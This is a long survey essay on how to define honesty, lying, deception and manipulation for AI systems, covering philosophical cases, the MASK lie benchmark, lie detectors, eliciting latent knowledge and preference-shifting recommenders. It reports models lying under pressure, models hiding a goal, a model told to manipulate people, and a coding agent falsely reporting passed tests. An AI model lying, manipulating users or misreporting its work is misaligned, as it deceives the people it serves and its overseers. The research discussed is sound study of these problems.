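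*Inside-Out* (Gekhman et al., 2025) offers a more measurable definition: a model's knowledge of the answer to a question is the fraction of pairs of correct and incorrect answers in which the correct one scores higher. If "Berlin" scores higher than nine out of ten wrong answers, the model's knowledge of Germany's capital is 0.9. The scores can be external, taken from the probabilities the model gives to its answers, or internal, taken from a simple classifier trained on its internal activity. In three open-weight models, the internal scores showed on average 40% more knowledge than the external ones, so the models had information that they didn't express. This definition is close to what Flint was looking for, but using it requires a list of questions with known right and wrong answers, so the owner of the vacuum cleaner would have to suspect that it had been studying psychology before they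 could test it for that knowledge.

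## Honesty

A model looks dishonest when it gives the wrong answer even though its internal scores are higher for the right one. Whether it is dishonest depends on what honesty is, and the word covers several things that are easy to confuse.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) has examples that separate lying, deceiving and misleading. Sophie tells Nicole that she didn't get any homework, and Nicole doesn't believe her. Sophie has lied, because a lie doesn't have to be believed, but she hasn't deceived Nicole, who has no false belief about the homework. Kant described a person who packs a bag as though going on holiday, in order to catch a thief. If the thief falls for it, this person has deceived him without saying anything. Many philosophers use "mislead" more widely than "deceive", to include accidents. In this sense, Steffi misleads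 Paul when she tells him about a talk on Lewis and the Christians, meaning the philosopher David Lewis, and he expects a talk on C. S. Lewis.

Honesty is different from saying what is true. If George sincerely says that the enemy has weapons of mass destruction when it has none, he is wrong but isn't lying. Honesty is also a lasting trait, not a feature of one statement. A man with nothing to hide may go for years without lying, but we would want to know what he does under pressure before we called him honest.

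### The traditional definition of lying

Philosophers have worked harder on lying than on any of these other notions. The traditional definition has four conditions: the speaker must make a statement, believe it to be false, address it to another person, and intend that person to believe it to be true.

The requirement of a statement excludes false beards and fake limps, but a statement doesn't always need words. In a 1987 California case, a prospective juror named Eric Meza stayed silent and kept his hand down when the court questioned the whole group. The court treated his silence as a negative answer and found him guilty of perjury.

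The traditional definition of lying requires speakers to believe that what they say is false, so it excludes true but misleading statements. John asks Mary whether she has seen her ex-boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has been sick with mononucleosis for the past two weeks, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before. By this definition, she hasn't lied. American law takes a similar view of perjury. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), a lawyer asked a businessman whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account, and he replied that his company had once had one. That was true, but he had also had one himself. The Supreme Court overturned his conviction. Some philosophers think answers like Mary's are still lies, because the speaker communicates something she believes is false.

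The traditional definition of lying doesn't require the statement to be false. In Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*, guards interrogate a prisoner, Pablo Ibbieta, about where his comrade Ramon Gris is hiding. Ibbieta thinks Gris is with his cousins but says he is hiding in the cemetery. Gris has moved to the cemetery, and the guards catch him there. Ibbieta's statement is a lie under the traditional definition, but not under dictionary definitions that require a lie to be false.

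The most damaging counterexamples concern the intention to deceive. Thomas Carson described a student who has cheated in an exam and knows that the dean punishes only students who confess. The student tells the dean that he didn't cheat, knowing that the dean won't believe him. This seems to be a lie, but the student doesn't intend to deceive anyone. Philosophers call such statements bald-faced lies.

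The definition may also be too broad. A con artist in a bar jokes to his victim, "Yeah, I am a billionaire. That's why I am in this dive." He hopes the victim will take him for a billionaire in disguise. He meets all the conditions, but some philosophers deny that he has lied, because he never asserted that he was a billionaire.

### Repairs that drop the intention to deceive

Defenders of the traditional definition can deny that the student lies, or argue that the student does intend to deceive. Jennifer Lackey, who devised the case of the visitor to Chicago, counts an intention to conceal information as deceptive. But it is hard to see what the student conceals from a dean who already knows. Most recent definitions require some kind of assertion instead of an intention to deceive.

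For Carson, a liar must make a false statement that he doesn't believe, in a context where making it warrants its truth, meaning that he promises or guarantees it. (Carson is willing to drop the falsity requirement.) The student warrants his statement because a formal denial to a dean carries a guarantee. However, Carson also writes that it makes no sense to guarantee something without inviting others to believe it. If so, the student guarantees nothing, and the definition excludes the case that motivated it. Carson accepts a similar result for two hardened negotiators who each expect the other to misstate his best price, and says that they aren't lying.

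Jennifer Saul simplifies this. A speaker lies if she says something she believes to be false while taking herself to be in a warranting context, unless she is using metaphor, hyperbole or irony, or making a slip of the tongue. Saul raises the hard case of a totalitarian state where citizens recite slogans that everybody knows nobody believes. She thinks it somewhat reasonable to say that these are not lies, but everybody concerned also knows the truth in the dean's office case.

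Don Fallis appealed instead to a norm of conversation. In his 2009 definition, you lie if you state something you believe to be false while believing that a norm against doing so is in effect. Mark Antony's speech is a counterexample. When Antony tells the Romans that Brutus is an honourable man, he is being ironic rather than lying, yet the norm is in effect and he openly breaks it so that they will conclude the opposite. In 2012 Fallis therefore required that the speaker intend to communicate the false thing itself. This excludes Antony's irony, but it may also exclude a statement that Roy Sorensen considers a lie. A musician's servant tells an unwanted caller, who can hear the piano, that he is only dusting the keys. The servant may intend to communicate only that his master won't come to the phone.

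Andreas Stokke's definition uses the common ground of a conversation, which is roughly what all the participants accept for its purposes and believe that the others accept. On his definition, to lie is to say something one believes to be false and thereby propose that it become common ground. The student does this, since he wants the dean to proceed as if he hadn't cheated, but Antony doesn't. However, people can accept things in pretence. Two guests at a party may refer to someone as "the man drinking a martini" because it is a handy description, even though both know that his drink isn't a martini. If this sort of acceptance is enough for common ground, then a speaker can propose that something become common ground without asserting it. If common ground requires something stronger, it is no longer clear that the student proposes to add to it.

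Each of these definitions relies on a term ("warrant", "norm in effect", "common ground") that has to be loose enough to count the student as lying and strict enough to exclude jokes, pretence and politeness. Philosophers tend to adjust the term to fit their judgement of whether the speaker is lying, much as epistemologists adjusted "appropriate" and "nearby" to fit their judgements of whether someone knows.

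### What people call a lie

In 1981, the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed instead that "lie" is a prototype concept with three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. They wrote eight stories, one for each combination of features, and asked 67 people whether the character had lied and how sure they were. Ratings ran from 1 (very sure it wasn't a lie) to 7 (very sure it was).

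| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moe has eaten a cake and denies it | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6.96 |
| Katerina says she is sick to avoid a test, and turns out to have measles | No | Yes | Yes | 5.16 |
| A guest praises his boss's dismal party out of politeness | Yes | Yes | No | 4.70 |
| A sports fan makes a transparent excuse that he is sick, and really is | No | Yes | No | 4.61 |
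| A boy on his way to play pool says he is going by the candy store, which has moved | Yes | No | Yes | 3.66 |
| Mary answers John's question about Valentino | No | No | Yes | 3.48 |
| A nurse mixes up two charts and names the wrong operation | Yes | No | No | 2.97 |
| John says, correctly, that another golfer stepped on the ball | No | No | No | 1.06 |

On average, stories with disbelief are rated 2.6 points higher than stories without it. An intention to deceive raises the rating by 1.5 points and falsity by 1.0. No single feature determines the rating, so a prototype fits the results better than a definition does.

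But an average near the middle of the scale can come from people who are unsure or from people who are sure but disagree, each of whom might have a strict definition. Armstrong, Gleitman and Gleitman showed that people give graded ratings even to odd numbers, which have a strict definition. The results are stronger evidence about which condition matters most. The four stories in which the speaker disbelieves the statement all scored above 4, the midpoint, and the other four all scored below it.

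Researchers still disagree about whether a lie must be false. In 2015 John Turri and Angelo Turri described a man who tries to mislead the authorities about where his friend is, but gives her true location by mistake. When people could answer that he had tried to lie but failed, most chose that answer. Alex Wiegmann, Jana Samland and Michael Waldmann objected the following year that the answer was ambiguous, since people might choose it to mean that the man had failed to mislead anybody. When they used other wordings, most people said he had lied. As with Gettier cases, the verdict depends partly on which answers people are offered. The dispute matters little for most practical purposes, because someone who lies but happens to say something true is no more trustworthy than any other liar.

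### Defining deception

On the traditional definition, to deceive is to intentionally cause someone to have a false belief that one knows or believes to be false. This definition too has counterexamples. Michael seems to deceive Gertrude if he convinces her that a bridge is safe when he has no idea whether it is, and it turns out to be dangerous. Carson's version counts this as deception because it requires only that the deceiver not believe what he makes the other person believe. In another case, Andrew operates on Ben's brain so that Ben believes there are vampires in England. This fits the definition but doesn't seem to be deception, so James Mahon added that the deceiver must cause the belief by producing evidence. Philosophers also disagree about whether it is deception to hide a newspaper so that someone won't learn about an earthquake. On one view it isn't, because the victim is only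 kept ignorant and doesn't acquire a false belief.

Deception may be harder for an AI designer to define than manipulation. A designer can rule out some manipulation by forbidding a system to aim at certain outcomes, without needing a theory of the people involved. Deception depends on what happens to the listener's beliefs, so its definition seems to need an account of how the listener thinks. It is also not enough to require that communication make people's beliefs more accurate, because a false statement can do that. Suppose your friend assumes that you always exaggerate and adds twenty minutes to any departure time you give him. If the train leaves at six and you tell him 5:40, he will correctly believe that it leaves at six.

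In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues proposed a formal definition of deception that doesn't require inspecting an agent's internal states. It uses causal games, which add decisions and payoffs to the kind of causal model that Halpern and Pearl used. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) illustrates the definition with a game between a signaller and a target. The signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the signaller can see which. It chooses whether to defend or retreat. The target sees this choice and decides whether to attack. The target earns 1 for attacking a weak signaller or leaving a strong one alone. The signaller earns 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for defending if it is strong or retreating if it is weak.

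In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only if the signaller retreats. A weak signaller that defends earns 2, because the target leaves it alone. If it retreated, the target would attack and the signaller would earn only 1. The target does well enough by trusting the signal, since nine in ten defenders are strong.

The definition has three parts:

- **Belief.** An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition is true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it is false. Facing a weak signaller that defends, the target holds back, as it would if it had seen strength. It would have attacked if it had seen weakness. So it believes, falsely, that the signaller is strong.
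- **Intention.** An agent intends an outcome if it would be willing to switch to some alternative policy were the outcome guaranteed anyway. If the target were certain not to attack, a weak signaller would rather retreat and earn 3. So it defends in order to prevent the attack.
- **Deception.** The signaller deceives the target about a proposition if it intentionally causes the target's decision, the target falsely believes the proposition, and the signaller doesn't believe it.

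A weak signaller that defends meets all of these conditions. The definition also covers true but misleading statements, since it does not depend on what anyone says.

Oddly, this definition implies that the signaller has no belief about whether it is strong or weak, even though it can see that it is weak, because it would defend either way. Its action counts as deceptive only because the last condition requires the absence of a belief. The definition also seems to include too much. Suppose a baker puts a cake in the window to attract customers, and a man buys it because he wrongly thinks that today is his wife's birthday. The baker intentionally caused the purchase, the man acted on a false belief, and the baker has no belief about the birthday. All the conditions hold, but the baker hasn't deceived anyone. A natural repair is to require that the deceiver cause the false belief and not just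 the decision.

Sahbane and colleagues also used the definition to train a signaller. They checked every new policy against the definition and rejected the deceptive ones, and the signaller learned the best honest policy. A cruder method, which removed the signaller's influence on the target during training, also prevented deception in this game. In a second game, where the signaller could earn something only by informing the target, the cruder method prevented it from learning anything. Checking against the definition still worked, but it requires going through every possible situation, which is feasible only in very small games.

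### Separating honesty from accuracy

Researchers who test language models can't usually write down the game. Many used to measure honesty by asking factual questions and counting correct answers, which rewards a model for knowing more. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) separates honesty from knowledge by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says when it has no reason to lie.

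One of their propositions is that the American poverty rate in 2020, which was 11.4%, was above 5%. The researchers ask the model about each proposition three times in neutral terms and add two further questions to check that related answers fit. If the answers are consistent, the researchers treat them as the model's belief. They also give the model a prompt that creates an incentive to say something else, such as a request for a press statement. If the model says in neutral conditions that the rate was above 5% but writes in the statement that it was below, it has lied. If it says "below" both times, it is inaccurate but honest.

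Ren and colleagues adopted the traditional definition, which includes an intention to deceive, but they didn't test for that intention. Instead, they tried to write scenarios in which a false statement would plausibly mislead someone. They also left out lies of omission. In effect, MASK measures how often a model asserts what it believes to be false.

Among the models the researchers report, the rate of lying ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power tended to be more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60), which is good evidence that the benchmark measures something other than knowledge. The researchers also asked GPT-4o afterwards whether it had told the truth, in a way meant to remove the pressure. Its answers agreed with their labels in 83.6% of cases.

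Scores have since risen a great deal. The leaderboard on Scale Labs' *MASK* page, which uses a private set of 500 examples, has a top honesty score of about 96%. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of one of Anthropic's reports, Claude Mythos Preview scored 95.4%, up from 90.3% for Claude Opus 4.6. Progress has been uneven. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) gives 88.3% for OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b but only about 45% for Meta's Code World Model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes the model as less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more likely to follow instructions to assert things it knows to be false when it judges them fairly harmless.

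A high honesty score can be misleading. The score is the share of cases in which the model doesn't lie, so evasive answers count towards it, and a model that never gave a straight answer would score 100%. Cases where the model's neutral answers are inconsistent also count towards it, because a model without a belief can't contradict it. Scale Labs reports that evasive and inconsistent cases together make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses.

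xAI has already changed how it grades lying to account for role-play. Its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) reports that Grok 4 lied in 43% of cases on a modified version of MASK, and Grok 4.20 in 27%. The later *Grok 4.6 Model Card* uses "MASK-Rectified", which doesn't count a response as a lie if the model is obviously and knowingly playing a role. Under this grading, Grok 4.5 lied in 0.67% of cases and Grok 4.6 in 1.90%. Since both the models and the grading changed, these figures don't measure how much more honest the models became.

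The revision is well motivated, since an actor who speaks a false line isn't lying. But many of the original scenarios assign the model a role, such as spokesperson, and Ren and colleagues had already tried to exclude obvious fiction. A human press officer who knowingly issues false figures is also playing a role, but is still lying. To decide which roles excuse a false statement, we have to answer the old question of what counts as an assertion.

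MASK also covers only part of dishonesty. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes Liars' Bench, a later collection of test cases that includes strategic omissions and evasion through irrelevant truths. Mary's answer about Valentino would belong in Liars' Bench, but MASK wouldn't count it as a lie.

### What a model believes

On almost all of these definitions, whether a speaker lies or deceives depends on what the speaker believes. This is seldom a problem in principle for people, but researchers disagree about whether language models have any beliefs.

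Ren and colleagues acknowledge the debate and treat consistent answers as beliefs. They point out that larger models give consistent answers more often, and that a model that has learned that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris uses that fact in response to many prompts. A sceptic can reply that a system trained to continue text will reproduce the consistency of the text it learned from. The computer scientist Murray Shanahan has argued that a bare language model represents only which words are likely to follow which, and that talk of its beliefs is at best convenient shorthand.

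Researchers have to choose a test even without settling this, and different tests give different results. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) defines a model's default belief as what its ordinary assistant persona consistently says, across five samples, when it has no incentive to lie. This makes belief relative to a persona. If training has taught the assistant to repeat a falsehood in every ordinary conversation, the falsehood is its default belief under this definition, and repeating it counts as honest.

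Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026), in *Telling FIBS*, set the word "deception" aside and try to detect only knowing falsehoods, which are statements that a model believes to be false. (They allow such a statement to be true by accident, so Ibbieta's would count.) On their account, a model believes something if any one of these conditions holds:

- The conversation contains clear evidence for it, such as the output of a tool.
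- The model says it with high probability once the researchers remove whatever pressure there was to deny it.
- The model does well on training data that it could do well on only by having learned it.

These conditions can conflict. Suppose a tool reports that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome. Under the first condition, the model may count as believing the report, and under the third, it counts as believing that the tower is in Paris. It would then state a knowing falsehood whichever city it named. One can answer that such a report isn't clear evidence, but then someone has to judge what the model should find convincing.

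Another response is to define honesty without referring to belief. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) measures what it calls epistemic honesty from behaviour alone, by whether a model declines questions it can't reliably answer and whether its stated confidence matches its accuracy. This is useful to a doctor who needs to know when a model is guessing. But a model could do well on both measures and still lie about something it knows well, which is the case that worries alignment researchers most.

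Researchers would like to read the belief from inside the model. The hardest version of this task is eliciting latent knowledge, which Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described in 2021. They imagine a vault that protects a diamond. A network called the predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show if the security system takes certain actions. To forecast well, it probably has to track the diamond itself. If a thief takes the diamond and fixes a photograph of it in front of the camera, the footage looks normal, but the predictor's internal state contains the information that the diamond is gone. The owner wants a second network, the reporter, to read that state and answer "Is the diamond still there?"

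Developers can train the reporter on cases where people know the answer, but at least two kinds of reporter would get all those cases right. A translator reports what the predictor has worked out, while an imitator reports what a person who watched the footage would say. Their answers differ only when the footage fools people, and the developers have no correct labels for those cases. So the training data can't favour the translator, and the imitator might be easier to learn.

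Christiano and colleagues looked for a solution much as philosophers look for definitions. One side proposes a training method, and the other describes a way the world or the network might be that would make the method produce the imitator. This standard is severe, because one coherent story is enough to reject a method that might work well in practice. In early 2022 the center offered prizes for proposals. It received 197 and rewarded 32, but none solved the problem.

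Experiments on real models have had mixed results. In 2023 Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested two methods of reading beliefs from a model's internal activity, and found that classifiers which did well on plain statements often failed when the statements contained "not". Hollinsworth and colleagues have since had more success. They used two models that both deny having a certain hidden goal, but only one of them is lying. Given one response of each kind, their best classifier ranks the lie as more suspicious 99.5% of the time. The visible text gave it no help, so it must have used something inside the models. However, the researchers could check the classifier only because they knew which model had the goal, and the owner of the vault has no such labels to check against.

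### A narrower target

A developer might therefore aim for only part of honesty, for example that a model never asserts what it represents as false. The table compares this narrower aim with honesty as a whole on the five tests.

| Test | Honesty as a whole | Never asserting what one represents as false |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agreement | Fails. Definitions of lying disagree about the student and the dean, and definitions of deception about omissions. | Partly passes. Most tests agree when a model contradicts a fact in its context, but not about role-play. |
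| 2. Counterexamples | Fails. The repairs have met new ones. | Too early to say. Role-play has already forced one revision. |
| 3. Coinciding conditions | Fails. Disbelief is close to necessary for lying, but it isn't sufficient, and no agreed condition closes the gap. | Fails so far. Knowingly contradicting a fact in plain view is close to sufficient, but a model can also lie about other things. |
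| 4. Clear terms | Fails. "Warrant", "mislead" and "intend" are all disputed. | Mixed. "Assert" is fairly clear outside role-play, but "represent" is not. |
| 5. Useful results | Mostly fails. The formal definition of deception has worked only in toy games. | Partly passes. Benchmarks and lie detectors rest on it, but no theorems do. |

The narrower target does better for much the same reason that differential privacy does better than privacy. The narrower target leaves out intentions and omissions, which cause most of the disputes, and keeps the condition that mattered most to Coleman and Kay's readers. But differential privacy is defined using only terms from probability theory, whereas "represents as false" has the same problem as "believes".

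It is also doubtful as a target for strong optimization. A model that can't assert falsehoods can still give misleading answers like Mary's, and training that punishes lies but not misleading truths encourages such answers. The model could also stop answering clearly. Worse, when what a model says conflicts with what it represents as true, training can remove the conflict equally well by changing either one. If developers penalize a model whenever a detector finds that it represents its own statement as false, they may get a model that tells the truth, or one that represents convenient falsehoods as true.

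The target is most secure where nobody needs to look inside the model. If a coding agent reports that a test passed when the log in its context shows that it failed, the report is false, and anyone with the log can check it. The agent might have overlooked the line and made a mistake rather than lied, but its user has good reason to want a rule against both.

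## Manipulation

A person can manipulate others without lying, so developers who want an honest AI usually also want one that doesn't manipulate people. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) introduces the subject with Irving, who wants Tonya to change her plans. Suppose she is about to take a job in another city and he wants her to stay. If he shows her that higher rents there will use up her whole pay rise, he is using rational persuasion. If he threatens to burn her house down, he is coercing her, because he leaves her only one acceptable option. If he tells her that her new employer is about to go bankrupt, knowing that it isn't, he is deceiving her.

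Irving could also make her feel guilty about leaving, nag her every evening, convince her that her friends will reject her, or make her doubt her own judgement until she relies on his. These are ordinary examples of manipulation. Many authors count deception as a special case of manipulation, but a person can manipulate someone without saying anything false. Irving could truthfully tell Tonya about every burglary in the new city until she is too frightened to go.

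### What philosophers have proposed

One idea is that manipulation bypasses the target's reason. Subliminal advertising would do that if it worked as well as people imagine. But none of Irving's tactics does, since Tonya can still think about his nagging. A weaker version requires only that the target not notice the influence. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum, for example, define manipulation as "hidden influence". This definition covers a surgeon who mentions a 90% survival rate instead of a 10% death rate because more patients then agree to the operation. It doesn't cover nagging or guilt trips, which people usually notice.

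In *(Online) Manipulation*, Klenk adds the case of two colleagues competing for a promotion. Adams knows that Wilson is a recovering alcoholic, and openly drinks in front of her and offers her drinks until she relapses. Adams hides nothing, but he seems to manipulate her. Klenk also objects that if manipulation had to be hidden, it would stop being manipulation as soon as the victim noticed it, so whether Adams was manipulating Wilson would depend on how alert she was.

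Counting every non-rational influence as manipulation would cover these cases, but it would also cover printing photographs of diseased lungs on cigarette packets and wearing a smart suit to a job interview.

In 1996 Robert Noggle proposed that manipulation is a kind of trickery. In his view, beliefs should be true, emotions should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters. A manipulator tries to make someone's state of mind fall short of these ideals. Shakespeare's Iago does this when he fills Othello with unfounded jealousy. *Interpersonal Manipulation* calls the trickery view the most influential account, but nagging is a problem for it too. Tonya may give in just to get some peace, without any false belief or misplaced emotion.

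Philosophers also disagree about whose ideals count. In a case from Anne Barnhill, a father tells his daughter that her parents will be "sick with fear" if she visits New York, and she cancels the trip out of guilt. He thinks she ought to feel guilty. If his standards are the ones that count, he isn't trying to give her a faulty emotion, so he isn't manipulating her.

Other philosophers explain manipulation in terms of pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King place it between persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts more than the target can resist. In their example, a doctor makes it clear that he will be upset if his patient refuses a drug. She isn't convinced that she needs it, but takes it to stay on good terms with him. This account covers nagging and sulking but leaves out Iago, who doesn't pressure Othello. Most philosophers who take this approach therefore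 claim only that some manipulation is pressure.

Klenk's own definition concerns the manipulator's attitude. Someone acts manipulatively if and only if:

1. they aim to get another person to do, think or feel something by a certain method; and
2. they disregard whether that method reveals to the person any reasons there may be to do, think or feel it.

Klenk first called this careless influence but later preferred "indifference", because "careless" suggested someone lazy instead of a clever schemer (*Rethinking Manipulation*). Irving meets both conditions if he would have used the guilt trip whether or not it showed Tonya a good reason to stay. The definition covers trickery and pressure, hidden or open. It also covers a parent who coaxes a toddler into a coat without explaining why, and much ordinary selling. Klenk accepts this and denies that manipulation is always wrong. This position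 is consistent, but a developer would need another definition to pick out the manipulation that an AI should avoid.

Since trickery and pressure each cover cases that the other misses, one could join them with an "or". Joel Rudinow proposed something like this in 1978, when he argued that a manipulator either deceives the target or plays on a supposed weakness. Such a definition fits the cases better than either half, but it doesn't explain why we use one word for both. Noggle suggested in 2025 that both work by inducing mistakes, because trickery produces a faulty state of mind and pressure makes people act against their own better judgement. But if Irving is going to sulk for a year, Tonya may sensibly judge that staying is less trouble, and he still seems to have manipulated her.

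Felicia Ackerman and Shlomo Cohen conclude that manipulation has no necessary and sufficient conditions. Cohen treats it as a cluster concept, like Wittgenstein's games, and says its instances resemble clear examples to varying degrees.

### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Most of these definitions assume a manipulator with aims and attitudes, which a recommender system may not have. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) therefore examines four properties that researchers might be able to measure in a machine, and describes the difficulties each one causes in a definition.

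A system has an incentive to change people if doing so would increase its reward during training. Researchers can draw a diagram of what affects what and look for a path from the system's actions to its reward that runs through the user's state of mind. A recommender rewarded for clicks has such a path, because it can get more clicks by making its users more predictable. But a system may never learn to exploit its incentive, and an untrained system could manipulate someone by accident.

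Requiring intent would exclude such accidents. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behaviour if we can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how that behaviour affects some objective. Researchers disagree about how to test for this, and testing is especially hard in systems that have no explicit plan to inspect.

Covertness is the degree to which people are unaware of how a system is trying to change them. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably requires it. They argue that someone who notices the influence and agrees to it has been persuaded, while someone who notices and doesn't agree has been coerced. Tonya is a counterexample because she may notice the guilt trip, resent it and give in, although Irving has left all her options open. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, also cite guilt trips as a problem for requiring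 covertness, though they think it is a good rough indicator of manipulation.

To decide whether a system has harmed people, we have to compare them with some baseline. If the baseline is how they were before, any large change looks harmful, including what they learn from the news. If it is how they would have changed without the system, we have to decide whether "without" means a random feed, a competitor's feed or no feed at all. Some researchers avoid such judgements by treating all intentional influence as manipulation, but that definition includes a program teaching a student mathematics at her request.

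### A recommender that changes its user's tastes

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) models the problem mathematically. In the standard model of an agent, a fixed function R(s, a, s′) gives the reward for taking action a in situation s and ending up in situation s′. The paper replaces this function with a family of functions R_θ, where θ is the person's state of mind, and lets the agent's actions change θ as well as s. The same person can then rate the same action differently at different times.

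In their main example, a recommender can either show Bob conspiracy content or do nothing, which counts as 0. Bob dislikes such content at first and rates it −100. But seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who rates the next item +100. If the system does nothing for a step, he returns to his original state. Showing him one item yields a total of −100, two yield 0 and three yield +100. If the system maximizes the sum of the ratings Bob gives as he sees each item, it will convert him whenever it plans at least three steps ahead. According to Carroll and colleagues, recommenders that use reinforcement learning to maximize clicks over time have roughly this objective.

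The total is 800 only because the converted Bob supplies nine of the ten ratings. The original Bob would give the same ten items a total of −1,000, and the converted Bob +1,000. No plan is best by both standards, so someone has to choose whose ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to choose, each amounting to a different notion of alignment. The table applies them to ten steps with Bob, starting from his original state.

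| Notion | Whose ratings count | What the system shows Bob | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Bob's at each moment | All ten items | Rewards turning people into ones who are easier to please |
| Final | Bob's at the end | All ten items | Ignores whatever he wanted earlier |
| Initial | Bob's at the start | Nothing | Would keep him a conspiracy theorist if he started as one |
| Natural shifts | Those Bob would have come to have without the system | Nothing | Can't help people develop better than they would have alone |
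| Constrained | Bob's at each moment, but the system must not change how his tastes develop | Nothing | Often leaves the system with nothing useful to do |
| Myopic | Only Bob's next rating | Nothing | Can favour clickbait, which pleases now and disappoints later |
| Privileged | Those of whichever Bob the designers consider right | Depends on the designers | Requires a decision about which Bob is right |
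| Unambiguous improvement | Every possible Bob's, and none may prefer that the system had done nothing | Nothing | Often permits only doing nothing |

Counting only the initial ratings doesn't prevent unwanted influence. In an example adapted from Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate being one. A system that serves his present ambition will push him into poetry and keep him there, even if he becomes miserable. Carroll and colleagues conclude that each of the eight notions either permits undesirable influence or is too cautious.

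Five of the eight would have the system leave Bob alone, which seems right for conspiracy content. But suppose the system offers piano lessons instead, and Bob hates the first one, loves the rest, and loses interest whenever the lessons stop. The ratings are the same, but now many people would want the system to persist. Carroll and colleagues also point out that changing only the story can make the influence seem desirable. A definition that uses only these ratings must give the same answer for the lessons and the conspiracy content, so it gets at least one of them wrong. Definitions of causation had the same problem when one set of equations described both a gang and a machine.

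The model cannot directly represent what people want to want. Bob might have asked for the lessons because he hoped to become someone who enjoys the piano, and Carroll and colleagues suggest that adding such preferences could help show which influence is legitimate. That would probably help, but a system that can change Bob's taste in videos may also be able to change what he hopes to become.

### Definitions in law and testing

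Regulators and companies have had to choose definitions anyway. Article 5 of the EU's AI Act bans subliminal and "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but only if they cause or are likely to cause significant harm. This raises the question of whether a chatbot has purposes. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests looking instead at the intentions of its designers or users, or asking whether the harm was foreseeable, as in cases of negligence. According to Carroll and colleagues, market manipulation has to be intentional in the United States but not in Britain. A blog post, *Types of Social Influence and Manipulation Without Intention*, takes the middle position that the influence must be non-accidental but needn't be intended. A recommender that shows a video because such videos have kept people watching would qualify.

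Requiring significant harm makes the ban easier to enforce but leaves out small harms that add up. An app that keeps someone scrolling when he meant to do the laundry does him very little harm that evening, though over a lifetime he could lose years.

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), most of them at Google DeepMind, define manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* as influence that deliberately circumvents or weakens a person's capacity to reason. This definition doesn't depend on the outcome. They hold that manipulation always does harm as a process, because it doesn't respect the person's ability to decide, whether or not it also leads to a harmful outcome. To measure the process, they count eight cues, including appeals to guilt or fear, false promises, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

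Researchers tested Gemini 3 Pro in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, an investment or a food supplement, and either discussed it with the model or read a set of cards. The model had a hidden goal of moving them in one direction. The researchers told it to use manipulative cues in some conversations, and not to deceive or invent misinformation in others.

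Another language model then searched the policy conversations for cues. It found at least one in 30.3% of responses when Gemini had instructions to use them and in 8.8% when it didn't. Both versions changed people's views about policy more often than the cards did, but they didn't differ significantly from each other. Across the studies, more frequent cues did not consistently go with more success.

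This could mean that the cues don't work very well, or that ordinary arguments did most of the persuading. The outcome measure can't distinguish these explanations, which is why Akbulut and colleagues call it "persuasive efficacy". Counting cues avoids that problem but brings back an older one, because an appeal to fear isn't always manipulative and may be a fair warning, as it is on a cigarette packet.

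### Byrnes's case against a definition

In May 2026 the alignment researcher Steven Byrnes argued in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)* that manipulation probably has no True Name, or none that would help with alignment. Byrnes studies how to make AI safe if it works like a human brain. Such an AI might want people to feel pleasure, and if it wanted nothing else, it might strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. A second motive, to respect people's preferences and norms, could prevent this. But preferences and norms can change, and Byrnes worries that the AI would gradually shift them until people accepted something like the drips. A robust definition of manipulation might rule that out.

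Byrnes thinks the ordinary concept of manipulation rests on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's wants originate in the self and have no earlier cause. This is why we feel slightly less in control when we learn that a hormone from an empty stomach makes us want food. Suppose Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does, and Ahmed presses it. We trace the action back to Bob's will and stop there, so we say that Bob manipulated him. If Ahmed had pressed it after good advice, we would have stopped at Ahmed's own will. In reality, biology and circumstances caused both men's wants, so neither chain of causes begins where we stop. Byrnes adds that we also tend to call influence "counsel" if we like it and "manipulation" if we don't.

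A confused concept may still have a precise replacement, as many everyday ideas about motion do in physics. Byrnes therefore reviews possible replacements and finds that several would rule out advice along with manipulation. Max Harms, who has developed a theory of corrigibility, suggests, as a stopgap, penalizing an AI for making people want different things than they would have wanted if it had done nothing. Byrnes objects that even a plain fact can change what someone wants, though he later conceded that this might be an overstatement. A general penalty on large effects has the same problem, since good advice can change a life as much as brainwashing can.

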